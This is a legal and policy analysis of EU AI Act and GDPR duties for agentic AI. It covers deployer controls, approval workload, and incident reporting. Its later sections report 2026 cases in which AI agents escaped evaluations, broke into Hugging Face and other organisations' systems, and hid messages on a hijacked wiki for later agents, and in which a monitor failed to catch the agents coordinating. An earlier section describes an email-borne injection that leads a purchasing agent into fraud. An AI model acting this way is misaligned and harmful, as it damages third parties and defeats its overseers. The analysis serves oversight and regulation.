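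The services that an agent calls need the same analysis. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains how their role depends on what the agent does with them. For the purchasing agent, the results would look like this:

| Service the agent calls | Likely position under data protection law |
|---|---|
| An exchange-rate service that receives no personal data and cannot identify a user | Outside data protection law |
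| A cloud service that reads scanned invoices for the agent | Processor |
| A register of company directors held by another body | Separate controller, which may be sharing data with the hotel group |

A controller needs a contract with each of its processors, which is difficult if the agent chooses services while it works. If the purchasing agent finds a translation service online and sends it a supplier's letter, the group may have a new processor but no contract with it. As with the recruitment agent, a fixed list of permitted services prevents this.

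**Purpose limitation.** A company that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Older software partly enforces this limit by design, because the payroll program cannot open the linen invoices. An agent with access to both payroll data and invoices can combine them. Suppose a manager at the hotel group asks the agent to find savings in housekeeping. The agent compares linen bills with staff rotas and sickness records, and reports that one housekeeper uses more sheets after returning from sick leave. The group collected the sickness records to pay its staff correctly, but it now has an assessment of her work based partly on her health.

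Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* describes an agent that is asked to reschedule client meetings, then accesses calendars, searches several systems and sends messages. Every step involves personal data, and no human decides on any of them individually. Persistent memory makes the problem worse. Steptoe warns that it can build up detailed profiles of people without their knowledge and make it harder to honour requests for access or erasure.

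The best protection is to limit what the agent can search for each job and to delete its memory when the job ends. Instructing the agent to respect purpose limitation leaves the model to make a legal judgement that lawyers find difficult. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) adds that introducing an agent into an existing process will often be a genuine change in the data processing, so the company must reassess its compliance. A hotel group that added an agent to its invoicing and relied on the assessment it made for its old software would be making a common mistake.

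**Automated decisions.** Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Paying a company's invoice rarely has such an effect on a person, but rejecting a job applicant usually does, and Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the triggers for recruitment agents. If the purchasing agent rejects thirty applicants while clearing the mailbox, the group has a problem under the GDPR even if the high-risk rules don't apply yet. It could argue that automation was necessary for entering into an employment contract, but that would be hard to maintain when a manager could have read forty applications in a day.

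A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person gives the final approval. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A personnel manager who accepts every ranking within seconds is in much the same position as a lender who follows every score.

### What Articles 26 and 27 will add

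From December 2027, a hotel that uses the Lisbon firm's recruitment agent will have specific duties under Article 26:

| Duty | What it could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Connect only the tools and job types that the instructions cover |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Name a personnel manager who can overrule the ranking and has time to do so |
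| Ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it | Supply the criteria for the current vacancy, not those from an old one |
| Monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant | Compare rankings with the hotel's own reading of a sample of CVs |
| Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Make sure the contract allows it to export them |
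| Tell people that a system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Put a notice in the application form |

Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This would apply if the hotel used the agent to choose staff for promotion. Member states may set rules more favourable to workers, so a hotel group with staff in several countries cannot assume that one notice will be enough in every country. The training requirement goes further than the literacy duty in Article 4. When the European Commission proposed softening the literacy duty, it said that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

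Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A purely financial danger, such as an agent making a run of payments to fraudsters, does not obviously trigger these duties. The clause also assumes that the deployer followed the instructions, so it does not literally cover a hotel that connected its agent to a forbidden tool, although the hotel would already have breached its duty to follow the instructions.

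Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank whose agent scores consumers must carry out the assessment, while an ordinary hotel that ranks job applicants need not. The bank must describe:

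- the process in which it will use the agent, for how long and how often;
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face;
- how people will oversee the agent;
- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

It must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when any of these elements changes. Connecting the bank's agent to a new source of data would often be such a change. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The hotel may well have to carry out that data protection assessment for its recruitment agent, even though Article 27 does not apply to it.

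The exemption for older high-risk systems also covers deployers, because Article 111 applies to all "operators". A hotel that starts using an exempt recruitment agent in 2029 could therefore have no duties under Article 26, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

### Credentials, approvals and limits

The deployer's most important decision is which credentials to give the agent. The hotel group could let the purchasing agent log in as the chief accountant, which is quick and lets it see and do everything the accountant can. A separate account takes longer to set up but lets the group restrict the agent to the invoice folder and to preparing payments for recipients already on file.

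The group should set these restrictions in the mail server and the bank's software rather than in the agent's instructions, which a fraudster's email could override. Nannini and colleagues identify "privilege minimization outside the generative model" as a compliance challenge specific to agents.

Approval makes most sense for actions that are costly and hard to undo. An agent can match an invoice to an order without approval because a clerk can correct a mistake later, but it needs approval to pay a new bank account because the money may be gone within minutes. Emails to a regular supplier fall in between, so the group could let the agent send routine questions but require approval for any email that accepts a price or a deadline.

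Limits cap the loss when approval fails. If the agent can spend at most €10,000 a day and a clerk checks the bank statement every working morning, a fraud that begins on a Friday can cost up to €30,000 before anyone sees it on Monday. A €1,000 limit on the first payment to any new account would have blocked the €38,000 transfer. For deletion, a delay works better than a cap on the number of files. The agent could move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, without permission to empty it.

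The group should also decide in advance when to stop the agent, because a clerk who has to decide during an incident will probably wait too long. Reasonable triggers for the purchasing agent include an attempt to pay an account outside the approved list, twice the usual number of payments in an hour, missing logs, or news that the Lisbon firm has changed the model. At least one person on each shift needs the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager. Closing the agent's window may leave queued tasks running, so stopping it should include revoking its credentials.

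### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose the purchasing agent serves all the group's hotels and carries out 6,000 actions a day, such as opening emails, matching invoices and preparing payments. It sends 20% of them to a clerk for approval. A proper review takes three minutes, because the clerk has to open the invoice, find the order and compare the account numbers. A clerk can do this for six hours a day.

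Clerks needed = actions × share sent for approval × minutes per review ÷ 360

This gives 6,000 × 0.20 × 3 ÷ 360 = 10 clerks. The number changes quickly with the share:

| Share sent for approval | Requests a day | Hours of review | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 300 | 50 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 60 | 10 |
| 4% | 240 | 12 | 2 |
| 1% | 60 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the group has only two clerks and still sends 20% of actions for approval, they have 36 seconds for each request. Two clerks have enough time to check each request only if the share is no more than about 4%. Above that, they must either let the queue grow or approve requests without opening the invoices, which makes approval a formality. Managers waiting for deliveries will object to the queue.

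An organisation can therefore catch more fraud by asking for fewer approvals. Suppose a three-minute review catches 90% of bad requests and a 36-second review catches 30%, and that the 240 riskiest requests, mostly new accounts and large sums, contain 80% of the bad ones. Two clerks who spend three minutes on each of those 240 catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all bad requests. If they spend 36 seconds on each of the full 1,200, they catch 30%. The shorter list is better as long as it contains more than a third of the bad requests.

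These catch rates are invented, and real ones probably fall further as reviewers get used to an agent that is right, say, 999 times in 1,000. The AEPD warns of an "illusion of reliability", which Linklaters describes as an agent that looks efficient and consistent while people do not properly understand its behaviour. Steptoe adds that agents spread their decisions over many steps, which makes outcomes harder to explain and may reinforce automation bias. Both warnings are plausible, but neither includes a figure for how often reviewers miss a bad action.

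A deployer can measure how often its clerks catch bad requests. The group could plant 20 false invoices over a month, with the payments blocked, and count how many the clerks refuse. If they refuse six, the clerks' catch rate is about 30%, and the group should shorten the list or hire more clerks. A high approval rate proves little, since even a careful clerk would approve 99.9% of requests if 99.9% were sound.

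For high-risk systems, overloading a reviewer may also be a legal problem. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the "necessary support", and allowing 36 seconds for a three-minute check seems unlikely to satisfy that. However, the article sets no minimum time or staffing level and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

### How much control to expect from a deployer

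The hotel group cannot inspect the model, retrain it or see most of the developer's test results. Even if the group followed every instruction from the Lisbon firm, the agent might still act on instructions in a stranger's email. On this view, a duty to control the agent requires the group to guarantee behaviour that even the model's developer cannot guarantee.

Article 26 partly reflects this argument, since its duties on input data and logs apply only to the extent that the deployer controls them. But control is hard to define for an agent that collects its own input. Under the Act, input data includes data that a system acquires directly, which would include incoming emails. A hotel using the recruitment agent chooses which mailbox the agent reads, but applicants write the messages. The hotel could argue that it has no control over the messages, and an authority could reply that the hotel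 might have filtered attachments or accepted applications only through a form.

However, the group alone chose the agent's permissions. The Californian developer did not know that the bank account existed, and the Lisbon firm could offer a spending limit but could not decide how much the group was willing to lose. Even someone who does not understand language models can see that an agent able to pay any sum to any account may one day pay the wrong one. Employers have long limited what staff can sign for, even though they cannot know what their staff are thinking.

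The argument from permissions is convincing for payments and deletions, where a limit works whatever the reason for the agent's mistake, but much weaker for judgements about people. No permission setting will stop a recruitment agent from ranking applicants of one ethnic origin slightly too low, and a hotel might need to see hundreds of results to notice. The Omnibus now allows deployers to process sensitive personal data to detect such bias, under strict conditions and only where strictly necessary, but it does not oblige them to look for it. For such errors, it makes more sense to expect the provider to test the agent and the hotel to report anything odd.

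The hotel group's responsibility for permissions also depends on whether it had a real choice. If the Lisbon firm's agent won't run without access to the whole mailbox and the accountant's own bank login, the group can only accept those terms or buy something else. A careful buyer would reject them, but a firm that sells an agent on those terms has largely decided the permissions itself.

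## Detecting and reporting incidents

When the hotel group in Ghent discovers that its agent has paid €38,000 to a stranger, it will call the bank and probably the police, but the AI Act does not require it or the Lisbon firm to tell any AI authority. The Act has two reporting routes, one for models with systemic risk and one for high-risk systems. The purchasing agent is not high-risk, so only the Californian developer might have to report the payment, under the first route, and only if it learns of the loss and the loss is serious enough to require a report.

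### The two reporting routes

Article 55(1)(c) has bound providers of models with systemic risk since August 2025. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires them to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days.

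Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as the Lisbon firm's recruitment agent, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the member state where the incident happened. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. After reporting, it must investigate immediately, assess the risk and correct the problem.

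The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. For an agent, this could mean preserving the model version, instructions and memory it had at the time of the incident, even if the provider wants to replace the model immediately. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority, so a hotel using the recruitment agent cannot leave all the reporting to the provider in Lisbon.

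Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's page on the article gives a start date of August 2026, which was set before the Omnibus.

The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission took comments on its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) until 7 November 2025, and its page offers only the draft. The draft describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

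*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident, which matters particularly for agents. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. In Schnurr's hospital example, where three vendors' systems feed into one another, each vendor could truthfully report that its system had worked as designed. The Act is more flexible than the draft because it also covers harm that a system causes indirectly.

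### What counts as serious

Both routes use the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- (a) someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
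- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance on property damage takes into account the significance of what was damaged and how permanent the damage is. The loss of a stolen €38,000 may well be permanent, but it is hard to call significant for a hotel group. The same fraud at a thousand companies would be easier to call significant, but each company would see only its own loss.

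An intrusion counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four listed results, for instance because the agent copied customers' personal data and the company breached data protection law. An agent that enters a company's servers, reads some source code and leaves may not have caused a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding.

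### What signatories of the Code must report

The Code fills in much of what Article 55 leaves out. Under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, act legal explains, a signatory must report nine things to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. the evidence of the model's involvement;
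6. what the signatory has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected, such as data on near misses.

The first report covers items 1 to 7. If the signatory does not yet know something, it says so and files anyway. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal, one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

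The Code's deadlines resemble those in Article 73, with one important addition:

| Result of the incident | Code: first report within | Article 73: report within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for a widespread infringement |

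The five-day row matters most for agents that break into other people's systems. It covers breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list separately. A signatory could therefore argue that the row applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms, and the AI Office could reply that this reading would make the row almost useless.

Under the Code, the clock starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose that an agent running on the Californian developer's released model breaks into a freight company in Antwerp and copies its customer files. The dates are invented, and the developer has signed the Code:

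| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 February | The agent breaks in and nobody notices |
| 1 March | The freight company finds the intrusion and writes to the developer |
| 3 March | The developer confirms that its model was involved |
| 8 March | First report due, five days after confirmation |
| 5 April | First update due, four weeks later |
| 3 May | Second update due |
| 14 May | The developer and the freight company have closed the gap and restored the systems |
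| 13 July | Final report due, 60 days after the incident was resolved |

The process takes 132 days from confirmation to the final report, which must contain all nine items. However, the AI Office could argue that the deadlines ran from the letter of 1 March, because they also apply when there is reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The first report would then have been due on 6 March, and a developer that waited for certainty may already have missed that date.

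If the same break-in had permanently cut off a hospital's power, the two-day deadline would apply. The developer can also postpone the final report by arguing that an incident is still unresolved and sending another four-weekly update instead. A signatory can cover several similar incidents in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the earliest.

### Finding out in the first place

All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and suggests collecting feedback from users, offering anonymous reporting channels or paying outsiders who find faults. It also suggests watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use, which Hennis (2026) highlights in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A developer that did this well might discover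 its agents posting on someone else's website before the site's owner noticed.

Developers have difficulty monitoring their own agents because serious incidents are rare, so most alerts can be false. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent sessions a month and 100 of them involve an attempted break-in. Its monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. That gives 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff would need almost 1,700 hours a month to check them all.

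*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters's analysis for the Centre for European Policy (CEP), recounts an August talk by two OpenAI employees about the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the agents' written reasoning apparently showed that they recognised their actions as illegitimate. But the monitoring system did not catch the agents working together, and OpenAI found out roughly two months later through an unrelated outage. Küsters concludes that anyone who relies on reading models' reasoning must first deal with the false alarms.

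**Near misses.** A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident. If a clerk in Ghent had refused the €38,000 payment, that would have been a near miss in the ordinary sense. The Act does not use the term, but the Code does. Under Measure 2.1, signatories draw on near misses when they look for systemic risks. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its whole framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses are also grounds for updating a Model Report under Measure 7.6.

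But a signatory need not file a separate report for a near miss. The AI Office sees this information when the signatory reports a serious incident and includes related patterns, or when it updates a Model Report. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but the Office may learn of a pattern only after somebody has been harmed. The hotel group has no duty to pass on its near misses either. The California developer will hear of them only if the group's contract with the Lisbon company, and that company's contract with the developer, provide for it.

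Outsiders have few formal ways to report what they find. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels at the AI Office. The anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties. The third channel lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, so the Lisbon firm could use it. None of the three covers an independent researcher who finds a developer's agents on somebody else's website, though the researcher could still send an email. Such researchers uncovered two of the main cases in 2026.

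### How the rules worked in 2026

During 2026 several developers acknowledged that their agents had reached other people's systems without permission. Four cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic test the reporting rules best:

| Case | What the agents did | Who brought it to light | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into part of the platform's infrastructure | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
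| German wiki, May to July | Took over a dormant site to exchange messages | Four outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Used a software registry, and allegedly probed for a flaw | Outside security researchers | No |
| Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed in July | Entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic | Not confirmed for these breaches |

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and estimated that about 700 agents took part.

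On 31 July an EU official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline ended on 25 July. The press coverage doesn't make clear whether the formal report arrived by then. An informal briefing would have been enough only if it covered the items that belong in a first report.

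The wiki case involved much less damage but far more confusion. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that from 11 May to 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The four researchers who discovered the activity counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters had established that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

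Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the AI Office. On 7 September, in response to questions about the wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and Hennis took this to mean a report about the wiki. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face case but not the wiki. Regnier did not say in his quoted remarks which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

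Euractiv's version seems somewhat more likely, because it appeared later and treats the cases separately. But its account of the wiki relies on an earlier Euractiv article, and the Commission spokesman it quotes confirmed only that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems. Hennis's argument that OpenAI reported more than the Act required depends on the first version. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI has been reading the duty rather narrowly, as Euractiv suggests.

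RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. By 18 September, the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but it had no formal report.

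The known facts are not enough to support the claim in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the AI Act required a report on RubyGems. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its agents caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49). Even if the researchers are right, this may have been an attempted breach that did no serious damage, which sounds more like a near miss than a serious incident.

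Anthropic's three breaches fit the Code's cybersecurity category better. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but someone had misconfigured them and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had briefed the Commission before the disclosure. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said yes when asked in November whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents as the Act requires. She did not say which incidents the reports covered, so it is unclear whether Anthropic formally reported these three.

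Two other cases show how long companies can wait when they have no clear deadline. Fischer and Presta write that Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the government a month later by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

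The Code's staged reports are meant to prevent that kind of delay. A company can file seven incomplete answers within days and correct them in the next update. But the deadlines concern reports to EU authorities and do not require a company to tell the organisation whose systems its agent has entered, even though that organisation usually has the greatest need to know.

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission still lacked a full picture of the summer's incidents and had sometimes learned of them from the press. On 6 November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This limits any system of self-reporting, and shorter deadlines would not fix it.

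### Whether the Act reaches an agent under test

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on AI systems and models before their providers place them on the market or put them into service. The agents at Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's models were also being evaluated when they entered other organisations' systems. If the exclusion covers what the agents did after leaving the test environment, the companies may not have had to report to the AI Office.

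Küsters thinks the exclusion probably covers the Hugging Face case. The model that escaped was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and in his reading Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. He notes that aviation has independent accident investigators who look into test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code, new guidance or a separate mechanism, how companies should report incidents from pre-release testing.

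Others share this reading. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. He says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, also argue that the rules do not apply to the testing phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

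The Commission disagrees, though its statements differ. It told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with its large pre-training run. An unnamed Commission official quoted in the Euronews report gave a narrower account, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Regnier has likewise said that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the internal market.

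The Commission compares an agent that leaves its planned evaluation to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The comparison is appealing because few people would call breaking into another company's servers testing. The Act's exclusion for testing can be read the same way, as covering the planned evaluation but not what the agent does outside it. The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to deal with systemic risks also covers risks that arise during development, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything that happens before release.

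The Act's text is still a problem for the Commission. The exclusion depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market or put it into service, regardless of who the test harms. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose. An accidental break-in hardly fits that description. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel interviewed by Soares, calls the Act product legislation and says experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model before release.

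Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a position between the two in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare. They conclude that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

One way to reach that result is to look at which models took part. Two OpenAI models were involved. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the one chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. If the other was already on the market, OpenAI could owe a report because of it. On this reading, OpenAI would not have to report a later break-in by unreleased models alone, even if it did more damage.

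Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", without expressly limiting these to incidents caused by the models they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic are already such providers because of their released models, so on a broader reading they would also have to report serious incidents caused by unreleased models. A court might find that this reading stretches a duty attached to one product to cover another, and the court would still have to address Article 2(8).

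Even if the Act applies to an escaped agent, the incident must also be serious. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face attack met the definition, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The AI Office would have to show that one of these harms occurred or persuade a court that a cybersecurity breach is enough.

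The Code partly gets around the dispute. According to act legal, its commitments on incidents cover a model's whole lifecycle, including the period before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they have promised to track and report serious incidents during development as well. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with Article 55, and if Article 55 does not apply to a model under test, it is unclear what legal penalty would follow from breaking that promise.

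If a developer is unsure whether to report an incident, reporting seems the better choice. As Hennis points out, signatories of the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a first report does not have to be complete. A report could still lead the AI Office to ask difficult questions, but if the company stays silent, outside researchers may find the same traces, as they did in the wiki and RubyGems cases.

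### OpenAI's framework and the Commission's next step

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It published one on 16 September. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, and reports that OpenAI announced it alongside further cases of what the company calls misalignment, in which its models took unexpected actions.

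A company's own framework could usefully cover the events that the Act handles worst. The Next Web asked whether OpenAI's framework would set a threshold for misalignment that causes no damage, which is how it classified the wiki case. A developer could, for example, promise to report every time an agent reaches a system outside its test, whatever happens next. Neither the Act nor the Code clearly requires this. But a company can rewrite its framework at any time, and following it does not replace a report that Article 55 requires. Companies also face reporting deadlines under laws in several US states.

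The Commission may be able to act against OpenAI and Anthropic without proving that any of the break-ins was a serious incident. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then rest on the duty to assess and mitigate risks under Article 55(1)(b) rather than the duty to report under Article 55(1)(c). Both companies could still rely on Article 2(8).

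## Proving compliance: who holds which records

If the Commission opens proceedings over the break-ins of 2026, it will need test results, logs and internal messages that only OpenAI and Anthropic hold. The AI Act gives it strong powers to obtain them. An authority investigating why an AI purchasing agent paid a false invoice would have much weaker powers, and might find that nobody had kept the records needed to explain the payment.

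### Who can demand proof

The AI Office alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, and it prefers to start by talking. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, technical compliance dialogues are its first tool of choice, and it may use formal powers where these are not sufficient. Four articles contain those powers:

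- Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* page adds that it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
- Under Article 92, it can test the model itself. RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* gives two grounds: the information from the provider is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risks.
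- Under Article 93, it can request safeguards, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* shows that safeguards against systemic risk require a prior evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores one of these requests or gives misleading answers.

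*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the testing works. The European Commission can ask for a model's parameters, its source code and every level of access the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did, so that the provider cannot study the test and prepare for the next one. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

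When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because few organisations can test frontier models well and developers already hire them to comply with the Code. The best-qualified experts may therefore have the most contracts to declare.

Jurisdiction over an agent depends largely on who developed the model inside it. Under the amended rule on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office has exclusive competence if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the agent. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems in designated very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from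 police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

| Agent | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises the hotel group as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon firm's purchasing agent, on the Californian developer's model | National authority | National authority |
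| A purchasing agent that the Californian developer builds and sells itself | AI Office | National authority |

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the agent's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If the hotel group bought the developer's own agent and something went wrong, the AI Office would examine the developer and Belgian authorities would examine the hotel group.

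For the agents it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. *Article 75a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the Office order a company to retain data and documents. This may be the most useful of these powers for supervising agents because companies often delete logs on a schedule, though an order protects only the records that still exist when it arrives.

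National market surveillance authorities can access providers' documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission. An authority investigating a high-risk agent that can't get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Act does not provide this procedure for an ordinary purchasing agent. If an authority suspects that a company supervised by the AI Office has infringed the Act, it can ask the Office to act, and may wait up to four months to hear whether the Office will.

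Some member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to notify the Commission of their single contact point. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers three weeks after they took effect. Virkkunen described its requests to developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

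The EU separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

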